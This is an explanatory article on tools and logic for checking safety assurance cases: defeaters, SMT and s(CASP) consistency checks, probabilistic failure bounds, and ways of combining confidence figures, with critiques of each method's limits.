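The developers think she is mistaken. They attach a second defeater, D2, to D1: "The two protection systems do not share a power supply." They mark D2 as exact, meaning that it is the precise negation of its target. D1 is therefore false if D2 is true, true if D2 is false, and unsupported if D2 is unsupported. The developers then send an inspector to trace the cables.

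| Claim | At first | D1 raised | D2 added, no inspection yet | Inspector finds separate supplies | Inspector finds a shared supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System is safe | True | Unsupported | Unsupported | True | Unsupported |
| Side-claim | True | Unsupported | Unsupported | True | Unsupported |
| System handles H1 | True | True | True | True | True |
| System handles H2 | True | True | True | True | True |
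| System handles H3 | True | True | True | True | True |
| D1: shared supply | – | Unsupported | Unsupported | False | True |
| D2: no shared supply | – | – | Unsupported | True | False |

Raising D1 is enough to block the top claim. Adding D2 changes nothing until evidence supports it. If the inspector finds separate supplies, D2 becomes true and D1 false, and the side-claim and top claim recover their original values. Both defeaters can stay in the file as a record for anyone who later has the same worry.

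If the inspector finds a shared supply, the claims about H2 and H3 still remain true in the table, because D1 points only at the side-claim and the rules carry doubt only upwards along the links. An engineer would want to reopen both fault trees, since they may have assumed independent power. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that doubt can reasonably spread downwards as well, but argue that no calculation can determine which parts of an argument need correcting. More claims may therefore be in doubt than the tool displays as contested, and a reviewer may need to attach further defeaters by hand.

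### When a second defeater fails to clear the first

The outcome depends on marking D2 as exact. If the developers had left it as an ordinary defeater, evidence of separate supplies would have made D2 true but left D1, the side-claim and the top claim unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a defeater more loosely as refuted once there is a good argument for a second defeater that attacks it or part of the argument for it. Under their detailed rules, however, such an attack often leaves the first defeater unsupported, which is not enough to restore the main claim.

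An exact defeater must point at a claim or another defeater, and its target should have no argument of its own. If the target does have an argument, the tool ignores that argument. The tool cannot check that the defeater and its target are opposites, so the user selects an option to declare that they are. Suppose the developers had written "The shared power supply is reliable" and marked it as an exact defeater of D1. Good reliability data would then have led the tool to treat D1 as false, although the protection systems still shared a supply. An assessor should therefore compare the wording of each exact defeater with that of its target.

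Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a newly installed light. The main argument is that the light is OK because its bulb, switch and wiring all work. A defeater is that one of the three may soon fail. An exact defeater, backed by evidence that the bulb is an LED, makes "The bulb works now but will wear out" false. But nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so the original defeater remains unsupported and blocks the claim that the light is OK. The sensible response is to change the main argument to cover future failures.

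Under the published rules, the objection is true if any of the three possibilities is true and unsupported otherwise, so refuting all three would not make it false. This caution is justified because the light could fail from a cause that nobody listed. But it complicates eliminative argumentation, in which developers try to show that a system is safe by refuting every reason why it might be unsafe. Assurance 2.0 represents this by attaching the exact defeater "The system is unsafe" to the claim "The system is safe". Taken literally, the rules leave both claims unsupported even after developers refute every listed reason. The developers would need a further exact defeater, supported by an argument that the list is complete, which brings back the problem of unidentified hazards.

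The tool has also lagged behind the theory. In May 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues noted that Clarissa/ASCE did not yet support reasoning with false claims. Later that year, Bloomfield and Rushby described a plug-in that evaluates arguments with defeaters by these rules, but said the practical handling of defeaters needed further evaluation.

### What the tool reports and what evaluators must attest

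The tool can report whether an argument's structure is valid, what value each claim has, and which defeaters are still active. An argument is "open" if it has active defeaters or missing support, and "closed" otherwise. For each item of evidence, the structural check tests only whether it is present.

Before a closed argument counts as sound, human evaluators must attest that:

- the justification for each step shows that the side-claim and subclaims really do guarantee the parent claim;
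- the evidence is strong enough for the conclusions that the developers draw from it;
- the assumptions are credible;
- any doubts that the developers have chosen to accept pose a negligible or manageable risk.

Assurance 2.0 sets a demanding standard for these judgements, which Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility. Evaluators must be confident that no credible new information would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call an argument "fully valid" if it is valid, has no unresolved defeaters apart from accepted doubts, and consists of deductive steps. Only a person can judge whether a step is deductive, so the software cannot establish by itself that an argument is fully valid.

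Evaluators also need to know how developers closed each objection, or defeater. Developers can mark a defeater as "addressed", and the tool then treats it as a comment. They can also accept it as a residual doubt, and the rules then count it as false. Either choice can change the top claim from unsupported to true without any argument that the objection was wrong. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting objections, recommends recording the reasons for dismissing a defeater so that reviewers can audit them.

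Clarissa/ASCE treats every step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater. In Rushby's 2010 version, by contrast, the proof failed until reviewers had added their approval of each document. Bloomfield and Rushby considered giving each step a box for reviewers to tick, but preferred defeaters because reviewers can use them to record their reasons for disagreeing. The drawback is that agreement isn't recorded. If two arguments have the same structure and no defeaters, the tool gives the same report for both, even if reviewers have examined every step of one and nobody has read the other.

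## Finding contradictions and missing support among the claims

Two claims can contradict each other even if each has supporting evidence. The structural check in Clarissa/ASCE passes such an argument because it does not compare the meanings of claims. PVS may pass it too, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. People can look for contradictions by reading, but a case with 200 claims has 19,900 pairs to compare. Some contradictions appear only when three claims are taken together, and 200 claims form about 1.3 million groups of three.

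### Two values for one hazard

Rushby's formal version of the control-system argument takes the probability of hazard H2 from a fault tree. Suppose the developers redraw the tree to include a shared power supply, and add the new result to the file without removing the old one. Reviewers have approved both documents, so the file now implies:

```
fta(system, H2) <= 1/1000000     (original fault tree)
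fta(system, H2) =  1/50000       (revised fault tree)
```

`fta` is a function, so it has a single value for H2, and no number satisfies both lines. PVS can therefore prove that the system is safe and also that it is not.

An assessor could easily miss this, because the ordinary proof of safety uses only the first line, so PVS may find that proof and list the same axioms as before. Withdrawing approvals is no longer a reliable test either. If a reviewer withdraws the approval of H3's fault tree, the proof should fail, but the two contradictory lines about H2 are enough to prove that the system handles H3, or anything else.

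To test for consistency, an analyst gives an SMT solver only the premises, without the negated conclusion that a validity check would add. The solver replaces `fta(system, H2)` in the first line with 1/50000 and gets `1/50000 <= 1/1000000`, which is false, so the premises cannot all be true. The solver can also return an unsat core, which here would contain the two rules about the fault trees and the two approvals. If the premises are consistent, the solver can instead return a set of values that makes them all true.

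*Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) applies the technique to a contract for selling a pretzel bakery. The tool ContractCheck translated the contract into constraints for the SMT solver Z3. Transferring the bakery required Eva to own it, but another constraint made a bank the owner, and Z3 returned these two constraints as the core. When the researchers checked the payment date, Z3 found a workable example in which Chris pays on day 28.

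A core locates a conflict but doesn't show which statement is wrong. Both figures for H2 might be right, if the first describes the system before a redesign. The mistake would then be that the formula doesn't record which version of the system each figure describes. The file may also contain other conflicts, so the analyst has to run the check again after each repair.

Whether the solver finds a disagreement also depends on how people write the claims. If the developers had recorded the revised result as `fta(system, H2) <= 1/50000`, in the same "at most" form as the original, the solver would have reported no conflict, because a probability of one in two million satisfies both lines. The analysts' figures would still have differed by a factor of 20.

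Most claims in a safety case use ordinary words, which are harder to check than numbers because they enter the formulas as uninterpreted symbols. For example, `low_risk(H2)` and `high_risk(H2)` are consistent unless somebody adds an axiom that a hazard cannot be both.

### Recording objects, properties and environments

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to check the claims in an assurance case in Clarissa/ASCE. The method is based on the observation that a claim usually asserts that some object has some property in some environment. Whoever writes a claim keeps the English sentence and fills in separate fields for the object, property and environment. For "ArduCopter Software is fit for purpose in its Intended Environment", the object is the ArduCopter software, the property is "fit for purpose"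 and the environment is the intended one.

ArduCopter is open-source autopilot software for drones, and the team used it as a case study. Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *CLARISSA* (2023), explain that the drone's mission is to carry out surveillance on its own while staying inside a fixed boundary. The argument that its software is fit for purpose has three branches:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is what people actually want from the software.
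- **Correctness:** the software behaves as specified.
- **Innocuity:** the software has no unacceptable effects. Here the developers cite formal analyses to show that it contains no known hazards or vulnerabilities.

One claim may mention several objects and properties, so the author also has to choose how they pair up. "The high-level and low-level requirements are consistent and verifiable" could mean that each set is consistent in itself or that the two sets are consistent with each other. The tool has a setting for each reading, and a third for cases where each property belongs to a particular object. The setting is off by default, and the tool then exports the claim without splitting it into separate properties. Rules that depend on those properties would presumably miss the claim, so an assessor should check that authors have chosen a setting.

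A plug-in then exports the whole case as a logic program. In simplified form, the top step of the ArduCopter argument becomes:

```
fit_for_purpose(arducopter_software) :-
    possess_overarching_properties(arducopter_software),
    explored_as_means_of_compliance(overarching_properties).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The three branches are the "overarching properties", and the last line is the side-claim. Evidence becomes facts, and the top claim becomes a query the user can run.

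### Drawing conclusions from missing information

The program uses answer set programming, a style of logic programming that can handle incomplete information. A programmer writes facts, rules and constraints, and a solver looks for answer sets. An answer set is a collection of statements that breaks no constraint and contains only statements that the facts and rules support. The team's solver, s(CASP), works backwards from a query through the relevant rules, so it can return a short explanation of its answer as a tree.

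Answer set programming includes negation as failure, which treats a statement as untrue if the program cannot derive it. People reason this way when they conclude that no train runs at 3 a.m. because the railway timetable doesn't list one. In s(CASP), `not p` means that the program cannot derive `p`. A stronger form, `-p`, means that the program can derive that `p` is false.

The choice between the two matters for defeaters. In *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* (2024), Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues translate an assumption that somebody has challenged into this rule:

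`claim :- -defeater`

An uninvestigated objection blocks the claim under this rule, as Assurance 2.0 requires. If the rule used `not defeater` instead, the objection would have no effect, because the program could not derive it.

Conclusions drawn from missing information are provisional. If the railway adds a night train, the traveller has to give up the earlier conclusion. In the classical logic that PVS uses, a new premise never removes a conclusion, so a contradiction can go unnoticed. An s(CASP) user can write a constraint that forbids a particular contradiction. If the claims break it, the query fails, so the contradiction blocks the top claim instead of helping to prove it.

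### Justifying the top claim and reusing old arguments

Murugesan and colleagues define six checks. The most basic is whether the top claim is justified, meaning that the program can derive it and no unresolved defeater blocks it. The user runs this check as a query. If the query succeeds, s(CASP) displays the supporting claims and evidence. If it fails, the user runs the opposite query to find out why, and s(CASP) returns the unresolved defeaters.

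The paper describes success as showing that the top claim "can be indisputably deduced". This is too strong, because s(CASP), like PVS, applies each argument step without testing whether it is reasonable. In the ArduCopter step above, the property recorded for the side-claim is only that people have *explored* the overarching properties as a means of compliance. An assessor may well ask whether that is enough to conclude that the software is fit for purpose. The check still gives the assessor a readable account of why the derivation succeeded or failed.

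Another check concerns reusable subcases, which Assurance 2.0 calls theories. A theory is an argument with blanks, which experts can examine once and developers can then apply to many systems. The full ArduCopter case uses four theories. One covers static analysis (examining code without running it) and concludes that a tool T guarantees that code C of type X has property P. The developers filled in the Checker Framework as the tool, ArduCopter as the code and "binary" as the type.

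To apply a theory correctly, developers must use the properties it specifies and fill each blank with something of the right type. s(CASP) can check both conditions against lists the author has prepared. This check would catch a developer who entered the name of a test report where the theory needs a tool. But it would accept "binary", a permitted type of code, even if the chosen tool could analyse only source code, unless the theory also required evidence that the tool suits the code.

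### Conflicting claims

For the consistency check, people list combinations of properties that no object may have. Some conflicts are obvious to everyone, such as "safe" and "hazardous". Others depend on the field, such as "has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks". A rule for that pair might look like this:

```
false :- no_vulnerabilities(X), residual_security_risks(X).
```

`X` is a variable, so one rule covers every object in the case. s(CASP) searches for an object with both properties and reports any it finds.

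Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Analysis of Assurance Cases using s(CASP)*, use the example of an argument that a student called Tim is a safe enough driver to take a teenager, Jon, to a football game. One part of the case might credit Tim with good driving habits and another with bad ones. Any reader would see the conflict, but in the program that checks the case, "good driving habits" and "bad driving habits" are two different names. The program won't report the conflict unless somebody first writes a rule that one is the negation of the other.

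The same applies to numbers if authors put them into the names of properties. Suppose one claim gives H2 the property `below_one_in_a_million` and another gives it `one_in_fifty_thousand`. s(CASP) would need a rule that these two properties conflict, whereas an SMT solver finds the clash by arithmetic when the figures are numbers in a formula.

Evidence can also contradict a claim without appearing in the program. In a later version of the driving example, Tim's case includes the claim that he has never had an accident, but a testimonial to his good driving mentions a minor one. The solver works from the recorded fields, so it can find this conflict only if somebody reads the testimonial and records the accident as a property, and if a rule relates accidents to the claim.

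A similar check looks for reusable subcases that do not belong together. In the ArduCopter example, a rule flags any case that combines a subcase on testing for level C with a subcase on code coverage for level A. These are levels of rigour in DO-178C, the aircraft software guideline, and run from A for the most critical software downwards. The rule expresses a policy that developers should not mix levels. Breaking it is not a logical contradiction, because both subcases could be correct for the same software, and an assessor might reasonably accept an exception.

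### Missing claims

The adequacy check tests whether a claim has all the kinds of support that people have decided it needs. For the claim that ArduCopter's testing conforms to DO-178C, the rule requires test cases that cover the requirements, passing results from those tests, and sufficient coverage of the code's structure. Another rule requires the software to have all three overarching properties.

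Murugesan and colleagues give an example in which one of the three is missing. The query fails, and the explanation reports that the ArduCopter software lacks the property `is_innocuous`. An assessor would then know to look for a missing claim about harmful effects. The example only illustrates the tool's output, so it is not evidence that the tool found a flaw in the real argument.

Elsewhere the paper calls the same property `innocuous`. A person overlooks the difference, but a logic program treats the two names as unrelated. If the rule used one and the claim used the other, s(CASP) would report support as missing when it was there. The consistency check could also miss a real conflict because of mismatched names. The tool reduces this risk by having authors define a common list of objects, properties and environments beforehand.

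Completeness, in the 2024 paper, means that every object of a certain type has a certain property. The ArduCopter rule requires every assessment to be complete, so the solver looks for an exception:

`assessment(X), not process_complete(X)`

It found that the case did not contain the property `process_complete` for the security assessment. Because of negation as failure, an unfinished assessment and a finished one that somebody forgot to record produce the same result, and somebody has to follow up in either case.

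This kind of rule could also catch the deletion of the branch about H3, which the structural check misses. A rule that the system must handle every listed hazard would reveal the omission, as long as H3 remained on the list.

Murugesan and colleagues (2023) describe a broader rule that the case must use every declared combination of object, property and environment at least once. In their example, the list contains several types of vehicle inspection record, but Tim's case includes only one. They note that the case's author can either add the missing evidence or remove the unused types from the list. Removing them clears the warning without providing any more information about the car, so assessors should ask to see changes to the list as well as the final result.

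### Who writes the rules

People have to supply the rules for consistency, adequacy, completeness and compatible subcases. A clean report therefore means only that s(CASP) found none of the problems they defined in the properties they recorded. Without the rules, an assessor cannot tell how many conflicts the developers tested for.

It also matters who writes the rules. Developers who overlook a kind of conflict in their argument are likely to overlook it in their rules. A regulator or an independent team could write the rules instead, but they would need to use the same names for properties as the developers. Murugesan and colleagues acknowledge that adequacy rules require a deep understanding of the field. An incorrect rule will raise false alarms or demand too little evidence in every safety argument that uses it.

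The method looks most useful for arguments that change often. People can write a rule once and run it on every later version of a large case. A reviewer might reread only the parts that had changed and miss a conflict between a new claim on page 300 and an old one on page 12, which the rule would find. However, somebody has to fill in the three fields for every node and keep them consistent with the English. If an author rewrites a sentence but not its fields, the solver goes on checking the old claim. Murugesan and colleagues call filling in the fields tedious and have experimented with using language models to do it.

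### What the evaluations show

The 2024 paper reports positive feedback from authors and evaluators of assurance cases after case studies in avionics and nuclear reactors. It does not report how many real contradictions or gaps the tool found, how many it missed, or how many of its warnings were false. The 2023 paper states only that preliminary results "show promise". Later in 2024, Varadarajan and colleagues presented the checks as part of a system for updating a safety case whenever the software changes, but they did not report a detection rate either.

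Positive feedback is weak evidence for such a tool, because users can see the problems it reports but not the ones it misses. A stronger test would plant known contradictions in a realistic case and compare what the tool finds with what reviewers find unaided. The people writing the rules would have to write them without knowing which contradictions were planted, and the researchers would need to count the hours this took. Murugesan and colleagues improved the solver's search to handle larger cases, but they still leave the analysis of large cases built from several complex theories to future work.

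The survey of related work in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests that the wider field has similar limits. It found that tools for assessing assurance cases usually concentrate on structure and offer limited support for analysing content and evidence. Some studies it covers use logic to look for inconsistencies and counter-evidence, but most of these focus on logical fallacies.

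### Questions for human reviewers

Logic can also help people find contradictions without a solver. Bandur and McDermid (2015), in *Informing Assurance Case Review Through a Formal Interpretation of GSN Core Logic*, formalised part of Goal Structuring Notation to find the conditions an argument must meet to be internally consistent. From these they derived questions about ordinary safety arguments in English. Reviewers must be able to answer yes to every question before they can believe that an argument is free from inconsistencies.

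GSN calls claims goals. On a logical reading of GSN, which Murphy et al. (2025) also use in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, a parent goal should hold if all its subgoals hold. GSN diagrams also contain context elements, which supply background information. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role* quotes an early GSN specification that says a context element can refer readers to the full definition of a concept in a goal. Bandur and McDermid's interpretation combines the definitions and axioms from separate contexts, so definitions that are consistent within their own branches may conflict when combined.

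In the control-system argument, for example, the context for H2 might define a year as 8,760 hours of operation, while the context for H3 defines it as a calendar year in which the plant runs for 2,000 hours. Each fault tree could be correct under its own definition, but the same failure rate per operating hour would give a yearly probability more than four times as high under the first. A reviewer who asked whether both definitions could apply to the same argument would find the problem, even without a rule about the length of a year.

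## Checking the calculations in an argument

A claim in a safety case may state a probability, such as "H2 has a probability below one in a million a year". Assessors may also put a number on their confidence in a claim, such as 95 per cent confidence that the system handles H2. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls the stated probability internal, because it is part of the argument, and the confidence figure external, because it is a judgement about the argument. A prover can check that an internal probability follows from other stated probabilities. Confidence figures are harder to check, because researchers still disagree about how to combine them.

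### Proving a bound on a failure rate

Suppose H2 can occur only when something goes wrong in the plant and both protection systems fail to respond. The developers might write:

```
demands     <= 1/10                      (per year)
p_primary   <= 1/1000                    (per demand)
p_secondary <= 1/100                     (per demand)
p_both       = p_primary * p_secondary   (independence)
h2          <= demands * p_both          (per year)
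```

A prover can multiply these figures and confirm that `h2` is at most 1/1000000, the limit for a catastrophic hazard. The proof also needs the premise that none of the quantities is negative, which people would rarely think to write down. Without it, two failure probabilities of −1 would satisfy the formulas and multiply to 1.

The fourth line assumes that the two systems fail independently. If a reviewer removes this assumption, the laws of probability guarantee only that both systems fail together no more often than the more reliable one fails alone. The bound on `h2` then rises to one in 10,000 a year, a hundred times the limit, and the proof fails. The reviewer who suspected a shared power supply in the earlier example was in effect doubting this line. If a shared supply failed on one demand in 10,000, H2 could occur at ten times the permitted rate.

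Herencia-Zapana, Hagen and Narkawicz (2011), in *Formalizing Probabilistic Safety Claims*, work through a realistic case from NASA's research on air traffic. Software on board an aircraft predicts whether another aircraft will come within 5 nautical miles during the next three minutes. It relies on satellite positioning, which can be wrong, and on messages that the other aircraft broadcasts once a second, some of which never arrive. To allow for this, the software adds a margin to the distance and *d* extra seconds to the time. The paper shows that if the software then reports no conflict, a real conflict is possible only if at least one of these things has happened:

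- The measured position or velocity of either aircraft is wrong by more than a stated tolerance.
- The last *d* + 1 messages from the other aircraft have all been lost.

The proof is a piece of geometry. As long as the errors stay within tolerance and a recent message has arrived, the added margin is larger than all the errors put together. The probability of a missed conflict is therefore at most:

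`0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + (1 - 0.953)^(d+1)`

The four figures of 0.05 come from an aviation standard whose tolerances hold 95 per cent of the time. The chance that a message arrives when the aircraft are up to 60 nautical miles apart is 0.953. The bound is 0.247 with no extra seconds and 0.200 with three. The extra distance needed is only about 170 metres.

Adding the four error rates requires no assumption of independence, because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances. But the last term, which raises 0.047 to a power, assumes that losing one message does not make losing the next more likely. If a faulty transmitter caused all the losses, the term would stay at 0.047 however many seconds the software allowed, instead of falling to about 0.000005 after three. Herencia-Zapana and colleagues' general framework can represent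 such dependence, but only if someone knows what the dependence is.

A 20 per cent chance of missing a conflict would not satisfy any regulator. The paper attributes this high figure to the standard, which gives no information about the 5 per cent of cases outside the tolerances. With tolerances that held in all but one case in a billion, the bound on the chance of missing a conflict could be around four in a billion.

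Herencia-Zapana and colleagues call their result a "Proved Safety Claim", but they proved it by hand. They left to future work a version in the PVS theorem prover and a solver check that the independence assumptions do not contradict one another. Anyone translating the proof into PVS would have to correct an error in the text, which describes 0.953 as the chance that a message is *not* received. The formula behind that number approaches 1 as the aircraft get closer, so it must be the chance of reception. If the description were taken literally, the bound would exceed 1 even with three extra seconds, and the prover would still accept it because no probability is greater than 1.

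Theorem provers can handle probability theory. Daumas and Lester (*Stochastic Formal Methods*, 2006) used PVS to check theorems about how many arithmetic operations control software can perform before it loses accuracy. They wanted an alternative to worst-case analysis, which would lead to recommendations to replace systems that had run successfully for years. At NASA, Herencia-Zapana, Hagen and Neogi later applied probabilistic methods to the spacing of aircraft near airports (*A Framework for Probabilistic Evaluation of Interval Management Tolerence*).

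### Why doubt about the argument matters

A proved bound may still be wrong if one of its premises is false. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that experts can rarely be certain of a claim about reliability, so a safety case needs a formal treatment of their confidence as well. Bloomfield and Rushby give a simple formula for combining the two:

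`risk = P(ok) * risk_if_ok + (1 - P(ok)) * risk_if_not_ok`

Here `P(ok)` is the probability that the argument is correct. Suppose assessors are 99 per cent confident in the argument that H2 has a yearly probability of one in a million, and think the figure might be one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. The combined risk is then about 11 in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent chance that the argument is wrong, so refining the fault tree would achieve very little.

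The formula makes confidence figures seem valuable, but Bloomfield and Rushby give historical examples both for and against using them. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which a number would have prevented. Managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but those estimates left out their engineers' serious concerns.

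They also want a numerical measure of confidence because it could help developers decide how much testing to skip on a less critical system. An argument can remain sound when its developers test less thoroughly, but people should be less confident in it.

### The product rule and the sum of doubts

Clarissa/ASCE originally offered two ways to calculate confidence in a claim from confidence in the claims beneath it. Both start from logic. If a side-claim W and a subclaim S together imply a claim C, then C is at least as probable as W and S both being true. By the definition of conditional probability:

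`P(W and S) = P(W) * P(S | W)`

`P(S | W)` is the probability of S given that W is true. If S and W are independent, it equals `P(S)`, and confidence in C is at least the product of the confidences in S and W. Each additional subclaim adds a factor. Bloomfield and Rushby originally argued that the product is justified even without independence, because assessors judge each subclaim on the assumption that the rest of the argument is true, so the assessors' figure for S would already be `P(S | W)`. They conceded that some people would find this too aggressive.

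The sum of doubts does not assume independence. Doubt in a claim is 1 minus confidence in it. In a valid step, the parent claim can be false only if the side-claim or at least one subclaim is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of their doubts. The same reasoning allowed the NASA researchers to add their error rates.

In the control-system argument, suppose assessors have 0.99 confidence in the side-claim that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards, and 0.95 in each of the three subclaims that the system handles one of these hazards.

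| | Product | Sum-of-doubts bound |
|---|---|---|
| All three hazards | 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.849 | 1 − (0.01 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.84 |
| After deleting H3 | 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.893 | 1 − (0.01 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.89 |

The two rules give nearly the same figure, so with doubts this small it hardly matters whether the claims are independent. But both figures rise when the developers delete the branch about H3, even though this makes the argument worse.

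Bloomfield and Rushby pointed out this problem themselves in 2024. They answered that the step is no longer deductive after the deletion, so the developers would have to repair the argument and assessors would have to revise their figures. But the arithmetic does not show that these changes are needed, and the structural check does not detect the deletion either.

Under these rules, confidence in the top claim depends only on the figures at the bottom of the argument, so rearranging the steps in between does not affect it. Confidence also falls as the case grows. A case that rests on 100 premises, each with 0.99 confidence, gets 0.37 from the product rule and zero from the sum of doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advised using the results only to compare arguments, or parts of one argument, and attaching little significance to the absolute values.

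### Checking the figures that people supply

Each of these calculations begins with somebody's estimate of how probable a claim is given the evidence, written `P(C | E)`. This estimate can be high even when the evidence is weak. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a model of software testing, using invented figures. Before testing, the software has a 98.5 per cent chance of being correct, and passing the tests raises this to 99.5 per cent. Most of that confidence comes from the estimate made before testing. The tests themselves are weak evidence, because incorrect software would pass them about a third of the time.

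Confirmation measures separate the contribution of the evidence from prior belief. One of them is due to the economist John Maynard Keynes:

`Keynes = log( P(C | E) / P(C) )`

The result is zero if the evidence makes no difference and negative if it counts against the claim. With base-10 logarithms, the software tests score only 0.004. Evidence that raised an expert's confidence in the claim from 0.5 to 0.9 would score 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby still call "rather lukewarm".

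The likelihood form of the measure asks about the evidence instead of the claim:

`L-Keynes = log( P(E | C) / P(E) )`

Experts often find it easier to judge the probability of a test result (E) if the software is correct (C) than the probability that the software is correct given the result. The ratios `P(E | C) / P(E)` and `P(C | E) / P(C)` must be equal. The probability that C and E are both true equals both `P(C | E) * P(E)` and `P(E | C) * P(C)`, and dividing these expressions by `P(C) * P(E)` gives the two ratios.

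A tool can use this equality to check an assessor's figures. Suppose a second analyst draws an independent fault tree for H2, and it agrees with the first. An assessor is asked how this bears on the claim that H2 is within its limit, and gives four probabilities:

- 0.5 that the claim is true, before she hears about the second tree;
- 0.9 that it is true, given that the trees agree;
- 0.8 that the trees would agree if the claim were true;
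- 0.6 that they would agree, whether or not it is true.

The first two figures give a ratio of 1.8 and the last two give 1.33, so at least one figure has to change, but the tool cannot determine which. She could make the four figures coherent by reducing 0.9 to 0.67 or by reducing 0.6 to 0.44. The choice depends on the analysts. If the second one copied the first one's assumptions, they were already likely to agree, and she should lower her confidence in the claim.

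Coherent figures can still be wrong. An assessor who works out the fourth figure from the other three will always pass the check, however poor her judgement. The check is more informative if she estimates each figure separately, though the tool must then tolerate small differences. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend a measure that the codebreaker I. J. Good developed during the Second World War. It compares `P(E | C)` with the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. To use it, assessors must imagine that the system is unsafe and ask whether the evidence would look any different.

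Sceptics doubt that people can supply such probabilities. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people were judging how strongly the description supports each statement, which is what confirmation measures capture. This may well be true, but the doubt still applies to the calculations higher up the argument, because they use the plain probability `P(C | E)`, which the participants got wrong.

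### Twelve methods that gave implausible results

Researchers have proposed many other ways to calculate confidence in a safety argument. Graydon and Holloway tested 12 of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), a NASA report that also appeared as a journal paper in 2017. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. Most of the others used Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, in which people can leave some of their belief uncommitted instead of dividing it all between true and false.

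Graydon and Holloway took the examples that the inventors had published and altered them. They could make every method give an implausible result:

- An argument has 20 subclaims, of which 19 have high confidence and one has very low confidence. Several methods still give high confidence in the parent claim, so the good subclaims hide the bad one.
- Two subclaims have confidences of 95 and 50 per cent, and a method that averages them gives 72.5. If somebody divides the stronger subclaim into ten, each with 95 per cent, the average rises to 90.9, although nobody has learned anything new about the system.
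- In one Bayesian method, confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 99.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Confidence that the system is safe falls only from 90.0 to 86.4.

Graydon and Holloway also objected that inventors usually support their methods with a single example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer, rather than with a controlled experiment or a comparison with historical cases. This is weak evidence, because in the counterexamples, small changes to the same examples produced implausible answers.

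Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods fail because they use a single number to show both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, people judge soundness first and calculate confidence only for arguments that pass. Assessors would reject an argument with one hopeless subclaim before any averaging, and they would not accept a hazard list that was almost certainly incomplete.

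This explanation accounts for the extreme examples, but it depends on how much confidence assessors require before they judge a subclaim true. They might accept a subclaim with 0.80 confidence, which would then pass the soundness test. Averaged with 19 others at 0.99, it would lower the result only from 0.99 to 0.98. The separation also did not protect Bloomfield and Rushby's own product rule, since deleting a hazard raises the calculated confidence until someone notices that the argument is no longer sound.

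### The 2025 revision

In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby added a note to their 2024 paper. They had developed more precise methods that take into account why subclaims support a claim, and they no longer recommended the product and the sum of doubts for general use. A technical report followed in December.

The new method treats doubt about a claim as a collection of possible situations in which the claim would be false. Each subclaim rules out some of these. How to combine the subclaims depends on whether they rule out the same situations or different ones. The next table shows what happens to three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, using Bloomfield and Rushby's figures:

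| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
| Independent, and the claim needs all of them | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each depends on the success of the one before | Multiply the conditional confidences, here 0.90, 0.89 and 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Take a weighted average | 0.865 |
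| One covers everything that the others cover | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

The same estimates can thus produce anything from 0.55 to 0.997, so the assessor's decision about how the subclaims are related may matter more than the estimates. Once somebody has made that decision, a tool can do the arithmetic. It could also have caught a small error in the published table, which gives the weighted average as 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.865. That sum is 0.86, and swapping the last two confidences gives 0.865.

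The product rule is still correct when each subclaim depends on the one before. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) examined a claim that operators would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of a new kind of cyber attack. The operators would have to detect the attack, then revise the safety case, then take the system offline. The confidences in these steps were 48, 81 and 56 per cent, which multiply to about 22 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this result as exact because the later figures already assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. Barrett and colleagues stress that reliable figures of this kind are hard to obtain.

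Multiplying doubts is suitable when different kinds of evidence support the same claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90 per cent. The doubts of 0.05 and 0.10 multiply to 0.005, which leaves 99.5 per cent confidence. They then multiply this by 90 per cent confidence in the side-claim that the two kinds of evidence are diverse and independent enough, and get about 89.5 per cent, which is lower than the figure for testing alone. This calculation seems too severe, because the testing would presumably still be worth something if the two kinds of evidence shared a weakness.

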